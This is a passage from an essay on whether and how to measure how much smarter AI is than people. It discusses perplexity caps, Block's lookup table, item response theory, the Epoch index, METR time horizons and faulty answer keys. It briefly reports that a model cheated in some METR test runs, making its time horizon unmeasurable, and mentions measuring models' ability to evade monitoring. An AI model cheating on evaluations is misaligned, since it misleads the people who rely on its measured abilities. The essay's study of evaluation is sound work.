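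Kaplan also objects that developers can move the number by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test. Vladimir Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns it zero probability, so its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, however capable it is otherwise. A developer facing a cap on capability would have reason to look for subtler tricks of this kind. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan suggests that scrutiny by regulators might discourage such tricks.

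A more accurate model can have a higher loss. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident model needs a matching gain in accuracy to achieve a lower perplexity. Suppose two models answer ten questions with two possible answers each. The first gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine questions and 0.0001 on the tenth. It gets one wrong, and its loss, measured as log-perplexity, is 0.93. The second is more cautious and gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on seven questions and 0.4 on three. It gets three wrong, but its log-perplexity is 0.63. Perplexity penalises confident mistakes heavily, which makes sense for judging forecasts but less sense for measuring ability.

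Finally, each laboratory measures loss on its own code. A loss of 0.80 on repetitive code may be worse than 0.90 on unusual code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two laboratories' curves but not their levels. A shared test text would solve this if every developer kept it out of training. Kaplan worries more that a cap on pretraining could push laboratories to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. oaoage reports that Anthropic prefers to combine several measures, including models' ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

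Ivanov estimated how fast capability grows when loss stays the same. He used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. For each one, he measured the underlying pretrained model's loss (log-perplexity) on text newer than its training data, correcting for differences in tokenization. He then fitted a formula that uses this loss and the release date to predict a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

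Loss and release date together accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores. Of two models with the same loss, the one released a year later could be expected to score 6.9 points higher. The best open models gained 13.3 points a year, so scores at a fixed loss rose 52 per cent as fast as scores at the open frontier (95 per cent confidence interval, 35 to 75 per cent). If the leading closed models behave the same way, capping loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov stresses that they may not, especially once a cap leaves developers no way to improve their models except at a fixed loss. The estimate hardly changed when he measured loss on web pages instead, which weakens the objection to OpenAI's curve that recent models only look better because developers trained them on more code.

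### People as predictors

Any limit on how far AI may exceed people has to be measured from a human baseline. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tried to measure one in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*. On their website, people read passages of ordinary web text and repeatedly guessed the next token. Sixty people made more than 18,000 guesses and were right 29 per cent of the time. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 was right 49 per cent of the time on the same text. A much smaller model, with 125 million parameters, beat every participant except one, who had made only 70 guesses.

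A second experiment estimated people's perplexity. Participants saw the true next token beside one proposed by a small language model, and said how likely each was to be the real one. The resulting estimate was worse than the perplexity of even the smallest GPT-3 model.

Yet few people would have called GPT-3 smarter than humans overall. It usually got the product of two two-digit numbers wrong, and it could not have done a day's office work. It predicted text better than people because most tokens in ordinary text depend on familiar phrases, names and formats, and it had seen far more of these than any reader. Rare, difficult steps hardly affect the average prediction score. If a product like 317 × 46 appears once in 100,000 tokens, learning to multiply saves about 16 bits over those tokens and lowers log-perplexity by about 0.0001.

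The participants were new to this artificial game, but those who made more than 500 guesses did about as well as the rest, so a little practice didn't help much. A person with a calculator and an hour for each token would do better. A model might also do better if it could reason before answering, which the standard measurement doesn't allow.

AI therefore passed people on this scale years before it could do most of their work. If people score worse than GPT-3, their log-perplexity can't be the starting point for a limit on superhuman AI, because models that everyone considers safe would already be far beyond it. A laboratory could instead start from the log-perplexity of a model whose abilities it considers comparable to a person's. It would then need some other way to judge those abilities, and the limit would depend mostly on that judgement.

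### What a lower number would mean

Under this definition, a smarter mind is one with lower log-perplexity on an agreed text. A score of zero would mean predicting every token with certainty, which no mind can do. Programmers, for example, choose some variable names more or less at random, and no amount of intelligence would reveal the choice in advance. Nobody knows how much of OpenAI's test code is unpredictable in this way. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 covered 59 per cent of the possible improvement if the lowest achievable value is 0.6, but only a third if it is 0.3. Two minds that both reached the minimum would get the same score, even if one was far better at proving theorems or running a company.

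Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted "which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis". OpenAI learned that a log-perplexity of 0.76 went with new results in mathematics only after it had built such a model. Overfeed.news reports that Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but that phrase could mean almost anything. Log-perplexity is a clear operational definition because it specifies exactly what to calculate. But someone who knows only that a model scores 0.69 can tell how far it could compress a sample of code, and has to guess what else it can do.

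Models with similar log-perplexity can differ in ability. Those at about 0.90 have scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index. Defenders of the measure can reply that temperature scales didn't predict when lead would melt either, and someone had to melt some to find out. But that result then applied to all lead. If laboratories agree on a limit of 0.70, they will be choosing it before anyone has seen what a model at that level can do, and what it can do will depend partly on how they change it after measuring it.

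## Whether "smarter" means no more than "can do more"

A model's log-perplexity leaves people guessing about what the model can do. It may seem simpler to define intelligence by abilities in the first place. The argument for this capability view has three steps:

1. People can observe a mind's abilities by setting it tasks and seeing which ones it completes.
2. Whatever else intelligence is, it shows in abilities. If one mind is more intelligent than another, there is something it can do that the other can't.
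3. So one mind is smarter than another if it can do everything the other can, and more.

The tasks have to be mental ones, or a person who can lift a piano would be smarter than an equally clever person who can't. Even then, the third step doesn't quite follow from the first two. The second step is that extra intelligence brings extra abilities, but the conclusion also requires that extra abilities come only from extra intelligence. In the same way, flu causes fever, but not every fever comes from flu. The hardest cases for the view are those where extra abilities seem to come from something else.

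### What the view gains and leaves undecided

The capability view needs no theory of how a mind works, so it applies to any kind of mind. In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging machines by their typed conversation. The course text *24.09x Minds and Machines* explains that he wanted a definition that would fit people, machines and anything else intelligent.

AI developers take the same approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. They propose giving people and AI systems the same tasks and reporting the share of people each system outperforms on each faculty. Their list covers what a system accomplishes, not how it does so. According to *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024),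 the earlier "Levels of AGI" framework is based on capabilities rather than processes because researchers have little insight into how many AI systems work. Its developers acknowledged that the definition could change if that insight improves.

The view doesn't settle which of two minds is smarter when each can do something the other can't, and this happens easily. Suppose each mind has an even chance of being able to do any given task, independently of the other mind and the other tasks. With 10 tasks, one mind can do everything the other can about 11 per cent of the time. With 20 tasks, the figure falls to 0.6 per cent. People's abilities correlate, so one person can do everything another can more often than this, but a long enough list of tasks will nearly always include an exception. The same problem arises with AI models. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) found that a model with a higher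 score on ARC's puzzles did not necessarily place higher in a ranking based on which answers people prefer.

### Performance and competence

The first step of the argument, that people can observe abilities, is open to question because competence differs from performance. Competence is what a mind can do because of its internal make-up, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction to explain why fluent speakers make slips such as "I swimmed yesterday" even though they know the right form.

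*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) shows how psychologists use the distinction to compare different minds. Babies expect things to fall, and when they watch a puppet show, they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. They drop their favourite toys because they can't control their hands well, not because they know nothing about gravity. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which suggests that chimpanzees differ from children in their capacity for language, not just in their ability to speak.

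Firestone wants the same care in comparing people with machines. Researchers can give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or adapt the task to each. For example, image-recognition programs used to label certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" with great confidence. The programs had to pick from a fixed list of labels, so they couldn't answer "black and white stripes". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same labels, the people agreed with the programs more often than chance would explain. Machines still failed at some other tasks when the comparison was fair. People learned one task, judging whether two shapes were the same, from six examples. After a million examples, the best image-recognition network of the time was still not significantly better than chance.

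Success can also mislead. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake. He may have memorised the answers for these particular vases, or he may be separating worn vases from well-kept ones in a batch where the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Similarly, BERT, an early language model, did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but it relied largely on shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its scores fell when researchers wrote examples in which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) concludes that scores on current benchmarks still reflect a mix of memorised answers, surface patterns and real generalisation.

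Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has an ability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", where "trying" doesn't require intentions. Coincidental successes don't count, so a program that prints random text has no ability to answer questions, even though it could produce the answer to any question by luck. On this account, researchers infer an ability from many trials under varied conditions. A single failure is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability because, as *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) notes, the failure may come from an ambiguous question or from software that misread the answer.

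The human side of the comparison needs checking as well. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner warns against judging machines by an inflated picture of what people can do. A machine that sometimes contradicts itself should be compared with real people, who sometimes contradict themselves too.

The capability view can account for all this if "can do" means competence. But whether a success was a coincidence depends partly on how the mind achieved it, which the view was supposed to let us ignore.

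### Block's lookup table

Harding and Sharadin think that if Kevin had memorised every Ming vase in existence, it would be fair to say that he can detect forgeries. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block described a machine that takes this kind of memory to its limit.

Block imagines a huge team of programmers who list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies all make sense. Each time someone types a remark, a machine finds the listed conversations that match everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next sentence. It can therefore reply sensibly to anything for an hour. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply. He argues that a similar list of sights and movements could control a robot that acted as intelligently as a person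 in any situation.

Block was asking whether the machine has any intelligence at all, meaning thought or reason. He set aside whether one mind is smarter than another, but his example bears on that question too. If the team writes brilliant replies, the machine can do everything in an hour's typed conversation that an ordinary person can, and more. On the capability view, the machine is then smarter than the person, at least in conversation. Anyone who agrees with Block that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster will reject that conclusion, and so must hold that being able to do more is not enough to make something smarter.

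A limit on memory seems to exclude the machine. Block supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which makes 10^1500 possible conversations. If the machine stores just one reply to each remark, only the questioner's 50 sentences multiply the possibilities, but that still leaves 10^750, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block answers that a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition. He also considers a rule that an intelligent system must not need resources that grow exponentially with the length of the task. He says this rule concedes his point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the machine. It might also exclude people, since human thinking may only delay the exponential growth for long enough to be useful.

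A defender of the capability view can compare only minds that fit into, say, a large building. Applying this rule doesn't require looking inside a machine, and no machine that passes could hold Block's full table. A machine of that size that answered unrestricted questions well for an hour would have to be doing something cleverer than looking up whole conversations. The rule therefore repairs the view for machines that people might really build, but it doesn't change the verdict on Block's imaginary machine.

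A limit on time is less useful. A table built for a one-hour conversation fails after an hour, but programmers could in principle build one for any fixed length, and Block points out that no person could keep talking for 500 years either.

Block's verdict also depends on how crude the method is. He describes another machine that calculates the movements of every particle in your body to type whatever you would have typed. He says this machine is arguably not intelligent, but admits he hasn't fully argued for that claim. If the question is only whether the machine is as smart as you, it is much harder to say no.

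### Calculators, libraries and committees

A pocket calculator can multiply two eight-digit numbers instantly, which hardly anyone can do, but people can do many things that a calculator can't. The capability view therefore ranks neither above the other, which fits ordinary usage. But the result depends on the time allowed. With paper and an afternoon, a person can do the same multiplication and can also read and talk, so the capability view ranks the person as smarter.

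It is harder to say whether someone who picks up a calculator becomes smarter. If one of two equally clever sisters has a library, she can answer far more questions than the other, but few people would call her smarter, because her advantage is more like wealth or power. In a similar example from Block, Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The grandmasters are really playing each other, so Jones will either win one game and lose the other or draw both, even if he has no talent for chess.

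The view can handle these cases if it adds rules about outside help. Either both sisters may use the library or neither may, and Jones has to play one opponent at a time. Burnell and colleagues likewise say that people in a comparison should have the same tools as the AI system. They add that if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures its memory.

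Such rules require a boundary between a mind and its tools. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, recall Andy Clark and David Chalmers's argument that a notebook someone reliably consults can serve as memory, and should then count as part of that person's thinking. The same issue arises with software that stores notes for an AI model. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they admit this is like saying a calculator makes its owner more intelligent. Harding and Sharadin suggest counting as part of a model whatever stays fixed across all its tests. By that rule, a library one sister always carried would be part of her. They accept that the choice is largely a convention, so a different convention could change which of two systems counts as smarter.

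The sister could also memorise the library. She would then keep her advantage even if outside help were banned, although she would only have become more knowledgeable. Chollet similarly objects that developers can use training data to raise a system's skill without making it more intelligent.

Given unlimited time, a committee of ordinary people who can check the steps of a proof can prove every theorem that the greatest mathematician can. The mathematician is still smarter than they are, but not because of being able to prove more. The committee can write out every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and check each one until it finds a proof. For a proof of 1,000 characters in an alphabet of 50 symbols, it might have to check about 10^1699 strings. Any one member could do the same with enough paper and patience.

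A deadline restores the difference, because the committee would make no progress in a year with this method. But a deadline also makes speed count as intelligence, and its length can determine who wins. A mathematician might beat a hundred ordinary people over a weekend but lose to them over twenty years if they used the time to study. We also have to decide whether the committee counts as one mind or each member's colleagues count as outside help.

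### Intelligence as the underlying process

In most of these cases, the extra ability seems to come from something other than the system's own intelligence, such as the programmers, the grandmasters or unlimited time. This suggests that intelligence is the process that explains a mind's abilities. Block's version of this view, which he calls psychologism, holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. Two systems could therefore behave identically in every possible situation even if only one of them were intelligent.

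Under psychologism, a mind can be intelligent even if it works differently from ours. Block imagines meeting Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, and then discovering that their minds use quite different mechanisms. He thinks calling them unintelligent would be crude chauvinism. He claims only that some ways of producing behaviour, such as looking up every reply, don't count as intelligent.

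It is hard to say which ways do count. Block says his machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which may have something to do with general principles of learning and problem solving, but he admits he can't say much more. He also doubts that all intelligent behaviour shares one kind of process. Psychologists have studied human brains for more than a century and still disagree about what produces the general factor in people.

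The problem is greater with unfamiliar minds. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that language models often surpass people on tasks while processing language in strikingly different ways. Van Duijn and colleagues describe one of the clearest cases of identifying part of a model's process. Researchers trained a small model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They found that they could read the position of every piece from the model's internal activity, and when they altered that internal record, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. It was therefore using a representation of the board, not just repeating sequences it had seen. But Van Duijn and colleagues say such evidence is scarce for language models in general, and mostly absent for systems that use tools and act on their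 own.

Even complete knowledge of two minds' processes might not show which mind is smarter. Suppose scientists understood exactly how a human and a Martian prove theorems. To call the Martian's process better, they would have to point to something it achieves, such as harder proofs or fewer mistakes. They could call it more general, but that means it works on a wider range of problems, which is also an ability. The process view can explain why Jones and the lookup table shouldn't get credit for what they do, but comparing the remaining minds still depends on what those minds can do.

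### Where "can do more" is enough

The capability view works well for questions about what a machine could do to people or for them. A design for a deadly virus, for example, would be just as dangerous if it came from a lookup table. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends watching for specific dangerous abilities, such as sophisticated cyberattacks and expert-level virology, instead of asking whether a system counts as AGI.

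The view can also support the claim that a machine is smarter than people overall, if the machine can do every mental task that they can and more, with the same time, memory and outside help. It can't support the claim that the machine is much smarter, because it gives only an order. It also doesn't settle how many exceptions a superintelligence may have if it only has to be ahead in "virtually all" domains. If the machine is better than people at some tasks and worse at others, the view supports comparisons on individual tasks but leaves the overall comparison open.

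People who call someone smart usually also expect them to cope with new problems. Past successes support this expectation only if whatever produced them will work on those problems too. Block's machine could have a perfect record for an hour and then be unable to reply at all.

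## Scales built from tasks, and what happens at their upper end

Comparing abilities can show that one mind is more capable than another, but not by how much. To measure the difference, psychologists and AI researchers estimate each task's difficulty and each test-taker's ability in the same units.

### Ability and difficulty in the same units

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that make these estimates. The simplest, the one-parameter or Rasch model, assumes that the chance of answering a question depends only on how far a person's ability is above or below the question's difficulty:

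chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

where e is about 2.718.

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of success | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 0.14 to 1 |
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 4 | 98% | 55 to 1 |

Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on every question. This fixes a weakness of raw scores, whose differences depend on which questions the examiner picks. Suppose Carla is two units more able than Ben. On an easy question, Carla might succeed 98 per cent of the time and Ben 88 per cent, a gap of 10 points. On a hard one, Carla might succeed 50 per cent of the time and Ben 12 per cent, a gap of 38 points. The difference in ability is two units in both cases.

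Real results may not fit the formula, so testers have to check. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, uses the Rasch model to find out whether the candidates and questions in its aviation English test belong on one scale.

Even a good fit doesn't prove that equal steps on the scale are equal differences in ability. If we replace every ability and difficulty x with e^x, the formula becomes ability ÷ (ability + difficulty). Its predictions are the same, but abilities of 0, 1 and 2 become 1, 2.7 and 7.4. So no set of answers could show which version has the right spacing.

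The method gives no finite estimate for a perfect score. A person's estimated ability is the value that makes their results most likely. On 100 questions of difficulty 0, someone who gets 50 right has an estimated ability of 0, and someone who gets 99 right has 4.6. But a higher ability always makes a score of 100 more likely. A person with an ability of 5 would get all 100 right about 51 per cent of the time, and one with an ability of 10 about 99.5 per cent. Statisticians can get a finite estimate by assuming in advance that extreme abilities are rare, but the estimate then depends on that assumption.

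### The Epoch Capabilities Index

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), Epoch AI applies this idea to AI, with whole benchmarks in place of questions. GPT-2 and GPT-4 would both score close to zero on a very hard mathematics test, and two recent models would both get nearly everything right on an easy one, so these scores would reveal little about how the models differ. But researchers can link different benchmarks into one long scale if some of the same models have taken them. The paper uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

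Their formula is the one above with a slope added for each benchmark. If a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, its slope is steep, and a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most. Epoch then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. According to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best.

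Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that ten points equal roughly 0.4 of a unit. That gain would raise a model's score from 50 to about 60 per cent on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and from 50 to about 88 per cent on one with a slope of 5.

Ten points on Epoch's index don't amount to any percentage of extra intelligence, because the index's zero is arbitrary. On the scale in Ho and colleagues' paper, where zero is the difficulty of one particular benchmark, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and Claude 2.0 scores 1.40, so GPT-5 seems nearly twice as capable. On the index, the same models score 150 and roughly 115, so GPT-5 seems only about 30% more capable. Ten points also don't correspond to a fixed gain in anything else. When Epoch launched the index, a rise of five points went with a doubling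 in the length of software tasks that models could complete, but the method doesn't guarantee that this will continue.

The index has no upper limit, although every benchmark in it has a maximum score. If Ho and colleagues' procedure did not penalise extreme values, a model with perfect scores on all the benchmarks would get an infinite estimate. The size of the penalty would therefore partly determine how far ahead that model appeared to be. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also uncertain, because few models have done well on them, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates it. The first model to do well on such a benchmark is therefore likely to get too high an estimate, at least until other models catch up.

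### Time horizons

METR uses a unit that is easier to understand, human working time. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that it completes with a 50% success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers pay skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and average the times of those who succeed. They then give the same tasks to a model and fit a curve that relates its success rate to the human time.

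The horizon measures difficulty. The model usually works several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. A long task has to be one connected piece of work, so METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's figures for models released up to April 2026:

| Model | Horizon at 50% success | 95% confidence interval | Horizon at 80% success |
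|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours | 49 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 3.9 to 11.6 hours | 90 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 8.5 to 55.1 hours | 3.1 hours |

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. If the curve for Mythos Preview kept its shape, the model would reach 99 per cent success only on tasks of three or four minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, which would require many more very short tasks to measure. A model's success rate also varies a good deal among tasks near its 50 per cent horizon. For GPT-5, that horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results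 on the rest.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) treat the method as item response theory with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. For its original curves, METR assumed that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

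METR has few tasks at the top of its scale. Only 5 of the 228 take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, says METR has to guess how long people take more often for long tasks than for short ones. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

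Cheating caused a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

Longer tasks would help for a while. METR's original plot showed horizons doubling about every four months. At that rate, a horizon of 16 hours becomes 128 hours after a year and more than 1,000 after two, which is about half a working year. Paying several people to spend six months on each task would be expensive, and the models would have improved again before those people finished. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains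 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include some that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones.

### Tasks that no human can finish

A time horizon makes sense only if people can do the tasks. Everyone who tried some of METR's tasks failed, and METR used estimated times for those tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how much such choices matter. Taking people's failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. If the human times are all wrong by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, so the speed of progress is better established than the length of the horizons.

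These corrections still assume that a human time exists. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) mentions that AI agents have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow that mathematicians had worked on for decades without settling. Those decades set a minimum for the human time, but nobody can tell whether people would have needed ten more years or a thousand. If two machines can both solve such problems, human time can't show which is further ahead.

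### Contests without an answer key

The physicist Arpad Elo designed a rating system for chess that avoids this difficulty by comparing players with each other. Elo's formula uses the same curve as the Rasch model, with an opponent in place of a question:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−rating gap ÷ 400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds by 10 and gives an expected score of 91 per cent. A lead of 800 multiplies them by 100 and gives 99 per cent.

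The rules of chess decide who has won, so a game can be scored without anyone knowing the best moves. Ratings can therefore extend well past the best humans. If a champion is rated 2,800 and a program scores 99 per cent against the champion, the program is rated 3,600. A newer program that scores 99 per cent against the first is rated 4,400, even though no person would be a useful opponent for either program. "Much smarter at chess" therefore has a definite meaning even for players whose moves people may not understand.

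But the meaning is confined to chess, and the scale stops at perfect play, because neither of two perfect players can get ahead of the other. Rating gaps also shrink before that point if strong players draw most of their games. A perfect player that won one game in ten against a very good program and drew the other nine would be expected to score 55 per cent, a lead of only 35 points. A player who wins every game has no finite rating, just as a perfect test score gives no finite estimate of ability.

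Researchers also calculate Elo ratings for general AI models by showing people two answers and asking which is better. This method covers many subjects, but it again depends on human judges. If the judges can't understand either answer, the rating may measure how convincing a model's answers sound.

### How quickly tests fill up

Most tests of AI still depend on questions with known answers, and Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get close to the maximum score. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a large collection of expert questions from many disciplines, was supposed to last longer. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best score on the full set was 8 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 per cent with tools.

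If all the questions were equally hard, that rise would equal about 3.5 units in the Rasch model. Another 3.5 units would take an AI model from 74.2 to 99 per cent, and the 3.5 after that would add only one more percentage point. Near the top of the scale, equal gains in ability produce smaller gains in score. People reading a chart of the scores could mistake this ceiling effect for a slowdown in AI.

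The strongest models score near the maximum on some new tests as soon as they appear. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) introduced 75 graduate- to research-level problems in quantum field theory, and the strongest models already got more than 95 per cent of them right. In October 2026, Chandra and colleagues tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems from current research in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49, for under $3 each on average.

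### When the answer key is wrong

Chandra and colleagues at first thought Astra had missed several more problems. They went back to the experts who had supplied the problems and found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every case.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues looked for such mistakes in six widely used physics benchmarks. In one case, a model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), where P is a weight. The grading program gave it no credit, although the expression equals the answer key's √6P/18. On the three benchmarks that use publicly available questions, the researchers attributed 148 of 152 apparent errors to the benchmark or the grader and the other four to the model. After they corrected the grading and removed or repaired faulty questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on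 the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3 to 78.7 per cent.

The corrected score covers only 116 of the original 202 questions, so part of the rise may come from dropping questions. For this benchmark, the auditors examined only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time, so they would have missed any question where its wrong answer matched a wrong answer key. Even so, many of the apparent model errors near the top of these scales were human errors.

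A faulty answer key can reverse a ranking. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 50 of them. A mind that answers everything correctly scores 950. A weaker one misses 20 of the 950 questions with correct keys, but gives the same wrong answer as the key on 25 of the other 50, so it scores 955. A few faulty questions hardly matter when test-takers make hundreds of errors, but they can decide who comes first when test-takers make almost none.

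Chandra and colleagues could correct their answer key because the experts could follow the calculations when they rechecked them. A mind much further ahead of the experts might give answers they could neither confirm nor refute. In mathematics, proof-checking software can sometimes determine whether such answers are correct.

### What made temperature scales trustworthy

Wedgwood's clay thermometer also had an upper range that nobody could check directly. Converted to Fahrenheit, its readings put the melting point of silver at about 4,700 degrees, while the modern value is 1,763. Practical experience with silver showed that Wedgwood's figures were wrong, but not what the right ones were. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes how investigators found better figures without already having a correct scale.

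They tried other methods, including measuring how much platinum or air expanded and how much ice a piece of hot metal melted. Each relied on an assumption that could have been false, such as that platinum expands regularly at great heat. But there was no reason to expect the methods to err in the same way, and people came to trust the stretched scale because the results were much closer to one another than to Wedgwood's.

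Measures of AI ability show some agreement. Ho and colleagues' capability estimates account for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. But the two methods are not fully independent. Both depend on tasks that a computer can score, many of them in software, and a developer who trains a model on such tasks may raise both results. Newer models have also been better than older ones at almost everything, so nearly any two measures of ability would correlate across models, just as height and vocabulary correlate among children because both increase with age.

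Evidence from real work agrees less well. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from the Epoch index with figures that OpenAI and Google reported for their internal work. At 80 per cent success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Hong found that the two models at the top of the Epoch index were among those that failed to meet Epoch's standard for an employee. On METR's open-ended tasks, models designed new tests for AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

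METR can reply that it never claimed its software horizons applied to all work. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, and its tasks leave out the background knowledge and other people that real projects involve. This is a fair defence of the measurements, but it also means that they measure ability at a certain kind of task. Their disagreement with real work is therefore a reason not to call them measures of intelligence in general.

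Researchers have only begun to test such agreement systematically. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* says that people often design benchmarks without formal notions of validity, reliability or calibration. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks to see whether two that supposedly measure the same thing help predict each other's results. It cites earlier evidence that many safety benchmarks rank models in much the same order as general capability does, so a benchmark's name isn't a reliable guide to what it measures.

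Chess comes closer to Chang's standard. Computers have worked out perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, so researchers can check whether programs with higher ratings also make fewer mistakes in those positions. Counting mistakes this way doesn't rely on ratings or human judgement. No comparable check exists for general intelligence above the human level, where even the experts who write the answer keys make mistakes.

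### Rating the tasks themselves

The Epoch index measures a benchmark's difficulty by how badly models do on it, so nobody can place a new benchmark on the scale until some models have taken it. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo has tried to work out a task's difficulty from the task itself. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, describes 18 scales for the demands that a question makes, such as the knowledge or the kind of reasoning it requires. A language model follows written instructions to rate each question on every scale. A system's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time.

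The result is a profile of abilities, which researchers can test by predicting how a system will do on questions from benchmarks it hasn't taken. Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues tried this with 15 language models and 63 tasks, and they predicted results better than methods that did not use the ratings. Such success is some evidence that the scales measure more than performance on one set of questions.

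The scales have no top in principle, because researchers can add a higher level if a system succeeds on everything at the highest existing one. But somebody has to write the harder questions and describe what makes them harder, and the language model has to distinguish them from easier ones. A rater may treat a question as impossible when a much smarter mind would see a short solution, or miss a difficulty that only such a mind would notice.

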